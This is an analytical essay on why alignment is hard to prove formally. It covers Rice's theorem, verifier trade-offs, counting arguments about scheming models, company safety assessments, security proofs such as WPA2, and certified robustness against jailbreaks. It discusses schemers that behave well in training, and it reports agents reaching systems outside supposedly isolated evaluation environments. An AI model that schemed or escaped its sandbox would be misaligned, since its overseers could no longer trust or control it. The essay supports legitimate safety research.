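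ARC's plan requires a mathematically defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores a model's outputs or states of the world for goodness. ARC does not have one, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of its agenda. He notes that no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality. He thinks the best current plans combine corrigibility, where the AI system defers to what the user later decides, with deference to the system's own guess about what an idealized version of the user would decide.

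Winer's preferred version of indirect normativity is more local than Yudkowsky's. The AI system would use the user's current preferences to keep her safe and help her learn about the world. It would leave the hard questions, which she can't answer yet, to her future self. He adds that the system must make the world better in her eventual judgement without influencing her to judge it favourably. He regards this as a real technical problem and thinks ARC's tools could help with it if they work at all, though he expects nobody will be able to test this for years.

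Deferral reduces how much people have to settle in advance. People who disagree about what a court should decide often agree on how it should decide, and they may find it easier to agree on a process of reflection than on a list of values. But somebody has to define idealization by specifying which facts the idealized person learns and in what order, how long she thinks, whom she talks to, and which changes to her character count as improvements. Different answers may lead to different values. Großmann makes the same point about a proposal by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. He finds the proposal more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process.

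The local version has this difficulty too. Suppose a woman asks her assistant whether to take a job abroad or stay and look after her father. After ten years abroad she might be glad she went, and after ten years at home she might be glad she stayed. "Do what her future self would endorse" then supports both choices, and an assistant that steers her towards one of them also helps create the future self who will approve of it. One could exclude future selves whom the assistant has manipulated, but the definition of idealization would then contain a thick concept, manipulation. The definition also omits her father's wishes, which already settles whose values count.

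If somebody proved that every process of reflection in a broad class leads a given person to the same values, people would not need to agree on which of those processes to use. Nobody has proved this, or even stated exactly what it would mean for moral views to converge. Applying such a theorem to alignment would also require the premise that an AI system ought to do what people would want after reflection. Someone who believes that reflection could make a cruel person more consistently cruel has a reason to reject that premise.

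### Expressing a value and justifying it

Miranda's claim about what formal statements can express covers values as well as love. Winer's remark about concise rules does not contradict this, since the right definition might be very long. But such a definition would undermine Miranda's division of labour, which depends on the statement being short enough for a person to read and understand. If the definition of good behaviour were a million lines long, checking the question could be harder than checking many proofs.

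Even a short, clear definition only expresses a value and does not justify it. Suppose one developer scores outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, and another scores them by the welfare of the worst-off person. The theorem prover Lean accepts both definitions. If two people can get either 10 and 1 or 4 each, the first developer prefers 10 and 1, because the total is 11 rather than 8, and the second prefers 4 each, because the minimum is 4 rather than 1. A prover can establish that the two scores disagree here and work out what else follows from each. To prove that an AI system ought to use the second score, it would need a premise such as "the worst-off come first", which the first developer can reject without making a logical error.

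Miranda leaves it to people to decide what they want, and says he does not know whether machines could ever learn to decide that for them.

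## Questions that depend on AI systems not yet built

Even if everyone agreed on exactly what it means for an AI system to hide its aims, and on how bad that would be, a developer could not give a theorem prover the question "will a model trained in this way hide its aims?", because "a model trained in this way" is not yet a mathematical object.

A neural network computes a function that depends on its weights. The weights come from training, which is also a computation. It starts from an architecture A (how the parts of the network connect), training data D, a training procedure R and a random seed s, a number that fixes every random choice along the way. If H stands for the agreed definition, the question is whether

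H(Train(A, D, R, s))

is true. Anyone who can fill in the four letters has an exact statement, and for a small network that already exists they could write it in Lean. For a system that a company may build in three years, most of the information is missing:

- **Architecture.** The company may not have chosen it yet, and may add memory or tools that change what the system can compute.
- **Data.** Much of it does not exist. People and other AI systems have yet to write some of the text, and the developer has yet to choose the tasks on which to reward the model.
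- **Training procedure.** Developers change it as they go, for instance when a run goes wrong or a test turns up something they dislike.
- **Learned behaviour.** This follows from the other three and the seed, but for a large model nobody knows how to work it out without more or less running the training.

A developer who has a model's weights can ignore how it was trained and ask only about the function the weights compute. Before training, "a model trained in this way" could be any of many models, so anyone stating a conjecture has to specify whether the conjecture covers all of them or most of them.

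### Rice's theorem

Nobody can prove that every program is honest, because some are dishonest. At most, one could hope for a general test that correctly determines whether any given program is honest. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out such a general test for every property of a program's behaviour, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

The proof shows that such a test would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Take the property "never lies to a user", and let L be a program that does lie. For any program M and any input w, build a new program N:

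1. N first runs M on w without showing the user anything.
2. If M finishes, N goes on to behave exactly like L.

N lies if M finishes on w, but if M runs forever, N never tells the user anything and so never lies. A test that could determine whether N lies would therefore determine whether M finishes, which no algorithm can always do. The same argument works for a property that a permanently silent program lacks, using an L that has the property.

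For example, M could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so a test that determined whether this N ever lies would also settle the conjecture.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, preprint) applies the theorem to alignment by treating an alignment property as a set of functions that programs can compute. It notes that the theorem covers only what a program does, not how it is written. For instance, it is easy to check whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

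The theorem also doesn't rule out answering the question for individual programs. If M stops immediately, for example, it is easy to see that N lies. Programmers who need a guarantee usually write the program so that they can prove what they need, rather than hoping that a general test will approve an arbitrary program.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI systems to finite machines that always halt, so that a checker could in principle try every case. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and room for 100,000 of them has 10^500,000 possible inputs, far too many to check. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that checking one finite machine gives no guarantee for the next one if the system can rewrite itself.

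The preprint extends Rice's theorem to this case. No algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying program, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. That goes too far if it means that no changing system can have one. Suppose a system may rewrite everything except a final filter that blocks messages containing a customer's password. The filter will still work even if the system's behaviour changes every day. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such a system has given up some generality, which is true, but its owner may not need that generality.

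### Theorems about a narrow class

Researchers can instead prove something about a smaller class of systems. For instance, they have tools that can prove that an output of a moderately large network of a simple kind stays below some limit for every input within a given range. But the theorem may not cover the system that somebody eventually builds. A theorem from 2016 about recurrent networks, then the usual choice for text, would not have applied to the transformers that began to replace them a year later.

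A system can also leave the class without new training. If a developer lets a transformer write out long intermediate steps and read them back, its computation no longer has a fixed length. Under idealised assumptions, such a model can simulate any program, so Rice's theorem applies again.

A theorem about all programs can't sort the safe ones from the unsafe ones, so a useful theorem has to cover a narrower class, which may contain only systems that nobody uses. Developers could avoid this problem by promising to build only systems within the class, but they would have to keep that promise even when a system outside it worked better.

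Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, describes the trade-off more exactly. The paper is also a single-author preprint, by an independent researcher. It assumes that somebody has already defined an exact alignment score, and considers a verifier that reads a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". People would want three things from it:

- Soundness: the verifier never approves a system whose score is too low.
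- Generality: it approves every system whose score is high enough, and its verdict covers all possible inputs.
- Tractability: it runs in polynomial time, like the verifier in ARC's no-coincidence conjecture.

Agarwal argues that a verifier can be any two of sound, general and tractable, but not all three. A slow, exhaustive check of a simple network is sound and general. A check over a limited range of inputs can be sound and tractable. A model trained to predict human approval can be used to score every system, which is general and tractable, but it approves some misaligned systems. A verifier that always answers "unaligned" is trivially sound and fast, and one that always answers "aligned" approves every aligned system.

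Older results imply that no verifier can be sound, general and fast. A sound and general verifier would give the right answer for every system. For simple networks that problem is NP-hard, so no verifier can solve it in reasonable time unless P = NP. Rice's theorem rules out even a slow verifier for systems that can imitate any program. Soundness and generality are therefore incompatible for those systems, and Agarwal's claim that any two of the three properties can be achieved together holds only for simpler ones.

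Agarwal adds two weaker arguments. One is part of a theorem that assumes both that alignment depends only on the function a system computes and that two systems computing the same function differ in alignment. These assumptions contradict each other. Lean would accept such a theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction, but the theorem would apply to nothing. Much of Agarwal's evidence for the second assumption concerns systems that agree on their training data but differ elsewhere, and so do not compute the same function.

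The other argument is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so it will miss misbehaviour on the rest. This is right for a verifier that only checks outputs, but one that reads the weights can sometimes do better. For example, if the last layer multiplies everything by zero, the output is zero for every input, and no testing is needed. The main conclusion doesn't depend on either of these arguments, because the first argument is enough.

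The result shows that every fast verifier fails on some system, so nobody should expect a fast, general-purpose checker that gives the right answer for whatever a company builds. It implies very little about a particular system, which may still have a short proof of safety. A developer can even design a system to have one.

Agarwal recommends that anyone who claims a guarantee state which of the three demands they have relaxed. Relaxing soundness gives statistical assurance. If a system passes all of 30,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. But nobody yet knows what kind of inputs a future system will receive.

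### The counting argument for scheming

A claim about most models might avoid the dilemma, since it allows exceptions. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses one such claim. A schemer is, roughly, a model that behaves well in training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. The report's strict counting argument is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" schemers that do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

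Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalizes correctly has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes its training data can do anything on new inputs. There are more functions of the second kind, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that fails on new data.

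They apply this to a real experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. After 992 training problems, the number of functions that fit the data is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

and the share of them that get even half of the other sums right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. Yet networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen. Bad networks exist too. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data, and some of these had weights close to those of networks that generalized well. Ordinary training just rarely ends up there.

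Both counting arguments treat every possibility as equally likely, and their conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. For example, suppose the training data determine a function's output on all but four inputs, where the output can be 0 or 1. Then 2^4 = 16 functions fit the data, and the developer intended one of them. If training is equally likely to produce each, the chance of getting the intended function is 1/16.

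Suppose instead that training favours functions with short descriptions, and give each function a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. If the intended function takes 3 bits to describe and the others take 8 each, its chance is

2^(−3) / (2^(−3) + 15 × 2^(−8)) = 32/47,

or about 68%. But the shortest description might belong to a function that nobody intended. The table adds this third case.

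| Weights | Chance of the intended function |
|---|---|
| All 16 functions equal | 1/16, about 6% |
| By length: intended function 3 bits, all others 8 | 32/47, about 68% |
| By length: one unintended function 3 bits, all others 8 | 1/47, about 2% |

The mathematics is the same in every row, and a theorem prover would accept all three answers. The right weights depend on an empirical fact about training. The counting argument does not specify a measure, a rule that assigns a probability to each set of possible outcomes, and without one "most models are schemers" is not a formal conjecture.

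It is also unclear what to count. In the online discussion of the essay, defenders of a revised counting argument point out that many settings of the weights compute the same function, and that simpler functions have more settings. Counting settings instead of functions can therefore favour simple functions without a separate simplicity rule. Another participant says the measure should perhaps penalise running time as well as length, which would give deception less weight, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story.

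Belrose and Pope object to counting goals in particular. They expect training to produce a collection of habits, to which people may later attribute a goal. Counting possible goals might make some sense if a model instead had a separate slot for its goal, and the rest of the model would pursue whatever the slot contained.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand made famous, which is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The puzzle has no definite answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord at random. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random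 inside the circle.

One reader of that post replied that the choice hardly matters for AI, because friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any measure unless somebody deliberately builds them in. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and gave an example from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs. Training is also a selection process, and developers put a great deal of information into it, but nobody knows whether they put in enough of the right kind.

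The parody refutes the strict counting argument, because giving every possibility equal weight does not describe how networks learn, but it is much weaker evidence that scheming is improbable. Developers can detect a network's failure to generalize by testing it on data held back from training. A capable schemer would also give the right answers on that data, so success there does not distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

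Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their estimate depends on evidence about the actual tendencies of training, but they list only a few, such as a preference for functions that change little when the input changes a little. Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of his argument, that scheming deserves real weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. He admits that this version is "not especially principled". It is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it contains no claim precise enough to prove.

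Experiments can help to find the right weights. In one well-known case, an agent trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. That is evidence about small game-playing agents, and extending it to a future model that understands its own training still requires an argument.

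### Overall safety assessments

Companies have to decide whether to deploy a model before anybody has settled these questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe what a decision of this kind might rest on. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, each generation helping to make the next one safe. Before every step, researchers would produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

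P(the next agent is not scheming | evidence).

A theorem prover could help with parts of this work. Bowkis and colleagues call proving a mathematical result a crisp task, because people can check whether it succeeded. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people make systematic errors when judging them, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of these. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model shows about a more capable one.

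Another is to combine evidence from studies that may share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which suggests that the next agent is not scheming. To put numbers on their example, suppose researchers begin with a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 in 2^10, a chance of about 0.1%. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that a 10% chance remains that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

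0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%,

or about 5%, some fifty times higher. No individual paper needs to contain a mistake for this to happen. A prover can check both calculations, but somebody has to supply the 10%, and may not have noticed that the papers share a theory at all.

Relying on a few key papers makes the arithmetic easier, but somebody must judge which papers are key. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make these problems worse. AI agents that share weights and training data may share mistakes, and training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make errors that no human would think to look for. One of the paper's examples is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model under test.

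Companies already publish judgements of this general kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, rates its alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 draws on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as very low risk. The company found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new worrying alignment properties.

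Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows more of the reasoning. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment which is present throughout a model, and which nobody has detected, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the claim:

| Evidence | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | somewhat unlikely |
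| The particular training processes used for these models | somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment of the models | unlikely |

None of the four lines of evidence supports "very unlikely" on its own. That stronger verdict depends on how independent they are, which is the same problem as with the ten papers. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models much weaker evidence.

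Critics differ on how well such judgements work. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but does not claim the model is unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

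Writing "very unlikely" as "below 1%" would make the verdict more exact but no easier to prove. A prover would also need a probability model that says how likely each test result is if the AI system is misaligned, and people would then disagree about that probability model instead.

### Premises that are unsafe to test

Scientists often start from assumptions they can't justify and correct them by experiment. Some assumptions about future AI systems are difficult to correct this way because the experiment could cause the very harm they rule out. For example, the most direct test of the premise that a system would not seize control of its developer's computers, even if it expected to succeed, is to give it a real opportunity to do so.

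*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but may provide little evidence of how it would work in patients.

People can train an AI system to make money in stages, rewarding it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real account, and finally for the value of a whole company. Each stage is riskier and more informative than the last, and an irresponsible company could learn something even from the final one. The note's author doubts that any test of alignment in a system more capable than people would be both reasonably direct and reasonably safe. One could ask human evaluators whether the alignment research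 looks good, but optimising for their approval may produce research that only looks good.

Researchers can test weaker models, or stage a false opportunity in a sealed environment, though the staged test helps only if the system doesn't notice and react to it. They must then also assume that their findings carry over to the real case. The note treats this assumption as a crux, and says whether it holds depends partly on how continuous the change from one model to the next will be. A reader replied that progress so far has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, which would make each inference from one model to the next easier.

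Small steps help only if errors do not accumulate. Suppose each model gives good grounds for trusting the next, and the inference is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that 50 successive inferences are all right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The real chance may be better, since a developer who catches a mistake early can correct it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that nobody catches until after a misaligned system is deployed.

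### The case for theory

Some researchers think the absence of these systems may instead be a reason to use mathematics. They compare alignment to finding a cure for a disease that nobody has caught yet, which doctors would have to study without running trials.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, argues in this way. Generally capable AI systems do not exist, so nobody can study them by experiment, and theory is needed to establish when guarantees hold and what they even are. Nayebi therefore models an idealised human and an idealised AI system without any assumptions about architecture. They exchange messages about a task until their estimates of some quantity, such as how good an outcome would be, differ by at most ε with a probability above 1 − δ. If the task has D possible states, the number of messages they need is at most about

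D + 1/(ε²δ²),

up to a constant factor. A task that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, so the bound is more than 10^30 messages. By contrast, Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²), however many states there are. For ε = δ = 0.1 that is about 1,000. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared beliefs because nobody can expect an AI system to start with the same beliefs as every person it works with.

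Theorems like these can be useful before anyone builds the system. The comparison shows that shared beliefs matter a great deal, which researchers might not have guessed, and the proof will still hold for future architectures. Nayebi also proves a lower bound showing that no method can avoid the growth in communication as the number of tasks or agents becomes exponentially large. Results of this kind can carry over to real systems because the model assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. If those agents need many messages for some set of tasks, weaker agents will need at least as many.

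The theorem's set of tasks may still not represent real ones. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as scheduling deliveries, can take exponentially long on specially constructed examples but is fast on problems that arise in practice. Real tasks may likewise have a structure that lets people and AI systems agree quickly, and Nayebi discusses conditions under which alignment would be more feasible. The agents in the model also want to reach agreement, so the theorem does not cover an AI system that only pretends to cooperate.

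Alex Turner and colleagues have studied a question closer to scheming, whether agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. In a simple model of decision-making with certain symmetries, they proved that if you take any goal and rearrange which outcomes it rewards, most of the resulting goals favour gaining power. They defined exactly what they were counting, which was missing from the argument about schemers. The theorem does not cover how developers or training pick goals, so anyone who applies it to a future system still has to find out how that system got its goals.

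## Questions about unknown adversaries

Even a developer who knew exactly how a future AI system would work could not list everyone who will try to make it misbehave, or every method they will use. Attackers will invent some methods only after the system is in use. The question "can anybody get this assistant to reveal a customer's password?" therefore seems to depend on a list of attackers and methods that nobody can complete.

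Security researchers avoid needing the list by describing what an attacker is able to do instead of how she does it. They define an adversary class, the set of attackers against which a theorem claims to hold, by what its members know, what they can see and send, and how much computing they can afford. The theorem then has the form

for every attacker A in the class, P(A succeeds) ≤ ε.

Suppose a bank picks a four-digit PIN at random, and its cash machines keep a card after three wrong guesses. Any thief who has the card but no information about the PIN has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in, however he chooses his guesses, because he gets only three. That theorem does not cover a thief who watched the customer type the PIN.

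### Opponents and ordinary ignorance

An attacker can read a theorem about a system and then choose an attack that targets the system's weakest point. An engineer who builds a bridge also faces unknown conditions, such as next winter's winds, but those winds don't depend on where the bridge is weakest.

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe how a hostile opponent makes even short cryptographic protocols hard to get right. The protocols they discuss consist of perhaps two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after publication, because the opponent can alter messages at will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts Satan's computer with Murphy's, on which a program has to survive only random errors and mistakes.

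Suppose a filter misses one harmful message in 10,000. If people send 10,000 different harmful messages without knowing which ones it misses, about one gets through. An attacker who finds that message can send it 10,000 times, and it gets through every time. The filter hasn't changed, and the one-in-10,000 figure is still correct for the messages used to measure it.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies an upper limit on how often an AI "judge" that screens messages will miss an attack, assuming new messages come independently from the same distribution as the calibration messages. The paper notes that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the certificate, and that it does not cover adaptive adversaries, who adjust their attacks to the defence.

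Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the same difference to decide what ARC may learn from samples. ARC wants to avoid assuming that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, so it has to examine the model's internals. But no analysis of the weights will show how often people ask for help with homework rather than with relationships, so somebody has to sample those inputs. Winer thinks this is safe because nothing has optimized nature the way training has heavily optimized the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

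The contrast is weaker when the inputs come from other models. AI systems increasingly read emails, web pages and code that other AI systems wrote, and training has optimized those systems too. Winer makes an exception only for data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful examples in the data.

How much this matters depends on what the other model was optimized for. Training a model to write recipes that cooks like doesn't reward it for misleading a safety estimate, so sampling its recipes may be about as safe as sampling human ones. But if a rival company's negotiating agent was trained to win concessions from assistants like the one reading its messages, its past messages may be a poor guide to its next one. ARC could in principle analyse the agent as it would its own model, but it would need the agent's weights.

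### How cryptographers define an attacker

Cryptographers have had the most success proving theorems about attackers they know nothing about. They start with a game that defines what counts as a successful attack. In a standard game for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The defender picks one at random, encrypts it and shows the result to the attacker, who guesses which message it was. The scheme is secure if no attacker in the class being considered does noticeably better than blind guessing, which wins half the time.

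The class usually contains every efficient algorithm, meaning every one that runs in polynomial time. Without this limit, an attacker could try every key.

The proof also needs a hardness assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. For some schemes, this problem is factoring the product of two large primes. Cryptographers show how to turn any attacker who wins the game into an algorithm that factors such numbers. If factoring is hard, no such attacker exists. The construction only gives the attacker messages and uses her guesses, so it works whatever method she uses. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the proof doesn't require examining attackers one at a time.

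This theorem is conditional, and its premise may be false. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it efficiently. Cryptographers who want to defend against attackers with quantum computers therefore need schemes based on other problems. Still, the proof replaces endless questions about possible attacks with one question that mathematicians have studied for decades.

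### A proof that left out a step

A security proof covers only the actions included in its model of the system. The best-known example is WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all secured Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it and the router agree on a new encryption key by exchanging four messages, called the handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof that covered the handshake. Twelve years later, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens) showed that an attacker within range could still decrypt traffic.

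The proof contained no error. It showed that the key stays secret and that the phone and the router are really talking to each other, and both results hold despite the attack. In a shorter report on the attack, Vanhoef explains that the proofs did not model when a device should install the key, or start using it. Installing a key restarts a counter, and the encryption is safe only if the device never repeats a counter value with the same key. An attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which caused the values to repeat.

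The encryption's own security proofs assumed that the values never repeat. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. He blames the difficulty of the work, since the number of cases grows exponentially as protocols get larger. A reader replied that combining the proofs would have been easy if the standards body had demanded it. The versions of Windows and iOS that Vanhoef tested escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by rejecting a repeated message, though a related attack still worked on them.

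The first fixes also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around them in 2018, and nobody had a model detailed enough to check the next ones. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built one from a standard of more than 3,000 pages. They included a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but had turned out to help attackers. The attacker in their model controls the whole network and can exploit repeated counter values, which models usually rule out by assuming perfect encryption. The model reproduces the attack when the fixes are left out, and they proved that the keys stay secret when certain fixes are in place.

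Researchers are still revising the attacker and the model. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) modified the 2020 model so that the attacker can also compromise keys based on common passwords. *What a Mesh* (2026) analysed part of WPA3, the successor to WPA2, and found that the written standard allowed an attack on authentication that programmers had already blocked in their code in 2019. So a proof about a standard can overstate the security of real devices, as with WPA2, or understate it.

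The 2005 proof already allowed for an attacker who could tamper with messages and replay them. Assuming a more powerful attacker would not have exposed the problem, because the model of the devices left out the step the attacker needed to exploit. Assumptions about AI test environments can also fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents in evaluations had reached systems outside environments the evaluators had assumed were isolated.

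### Guarantees within a set distance

An attacker can often change what an image classifier reports by altering a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers who blocked one way of finding such alterations usually met another. Certified robustness is an attempt to cover a whole class of alterations at once. For a classifier F, a picture x and a radius r, the certificate is a theorem:

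F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r.

Researchers usually calculate the distance by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. The adversary class contains everyone whose altered picture is within distance r of the original, however they found the alteration.

One common method, randomized smoothing, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the picture and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, the certified radius is

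r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. In practice researchers estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one value by 0.64, or all of them by about 0.012, roughly three of the 255 brightness steps.

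A real attacker has no reason to stay within this radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of rotating a picture or shifting it sideways. If a small shift changes a typical pixel value by 0.05, the new picture is about 2.8 away from the original, more than four times the radius, though it looks the same to a person.

A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. If a classifier calls every picture a cat, its answer is certifiably stable at every radius. If somebody tampered with a picture before the classifier saw it, the certificate may certify a wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for a successful attack. They accept that partial protection can improve security, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. This last objection is to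 how people present certificates, and the theorem is still useful where something keeps attackers within the radius.

The guarantees have improved slowly. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares networks designed so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten categories, the best result at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42) is still from a 2022 network, which gives a correct, certified answer for 49% of the pictures. LipNeXt's own networks are better on nearly every other measure. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet collection, a 2025 network in the same comparison reaches 12.1% at the largest radius shown.

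More training data improves robustness, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review, reports that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The highest robust accuracy it reports on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images, but nobody has certified that figure. Training the network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and researchers predict that approaching the apparent ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰.

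Other work reduces the computation certificates require or extends them to new threats. Randomized smoothing normally runs the classifier thousands of times for each picture, and *RRISE* (2026) replaces these runs with one run of a second model trained to estimate the result. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers attackers who tamper with training data. It works out which combinations of several kinds of tampering a model can withstand, rather than a single radius.

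Certificates are harder to define for language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that text has no direct counterpart to the noise researchers add to pictures, and that some parts of a prompt must stay fixed for the application to work. The distance between two texts is also a poor guide to how much their meanings differ, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording may preserve it.

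One early method, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to the characters in a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its certificate against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because a jailbreak's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It proposes a new certificate based on the rate at which known attacks weaken. This certificate is more realistic for those attacks, but it no longer covers every attacker within a fixed limit. Anyone who relies on it has to assume that the next attack will weaken at a similar rate.

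### Environments missing from the list

An AI agent has a similar problem if its designer has to specify in advance which environments it might be in. A Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the usual assumption, called realizability, that the agent gives the true environment a nonzero probability from the start. Without this assumption, the agent may still predict fairly well, but the existing proofs that it also acts well no longer apply.

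Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses, is implausible in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that a Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong when this assumption fails. Their framework, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of environments with no probabilities assigned among them. The agent takes the action whose worst case across the set is best.

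For example, an agent has to choose between actions A and B, which have these losses in four environments:

| Action | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the agent's designer thought of only the first three environments. The worst loss is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the agent picks A. If the designer adds the fourth environment, A's worst loss rises to 10 and B's stays at 3, so the agent picks B.

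A Bayesian agent's response to the same addition would depend on how likely it considers the fourth environment. If it gives the first environment a probability of a half and the next two a quarter each, it expects a loss of 1.5 from A and 2 from B. If it then gives the fourth a probability of 1% and reduces the others in proportion, the expected losses become about 1.59 and 2.01, so it still picks A.

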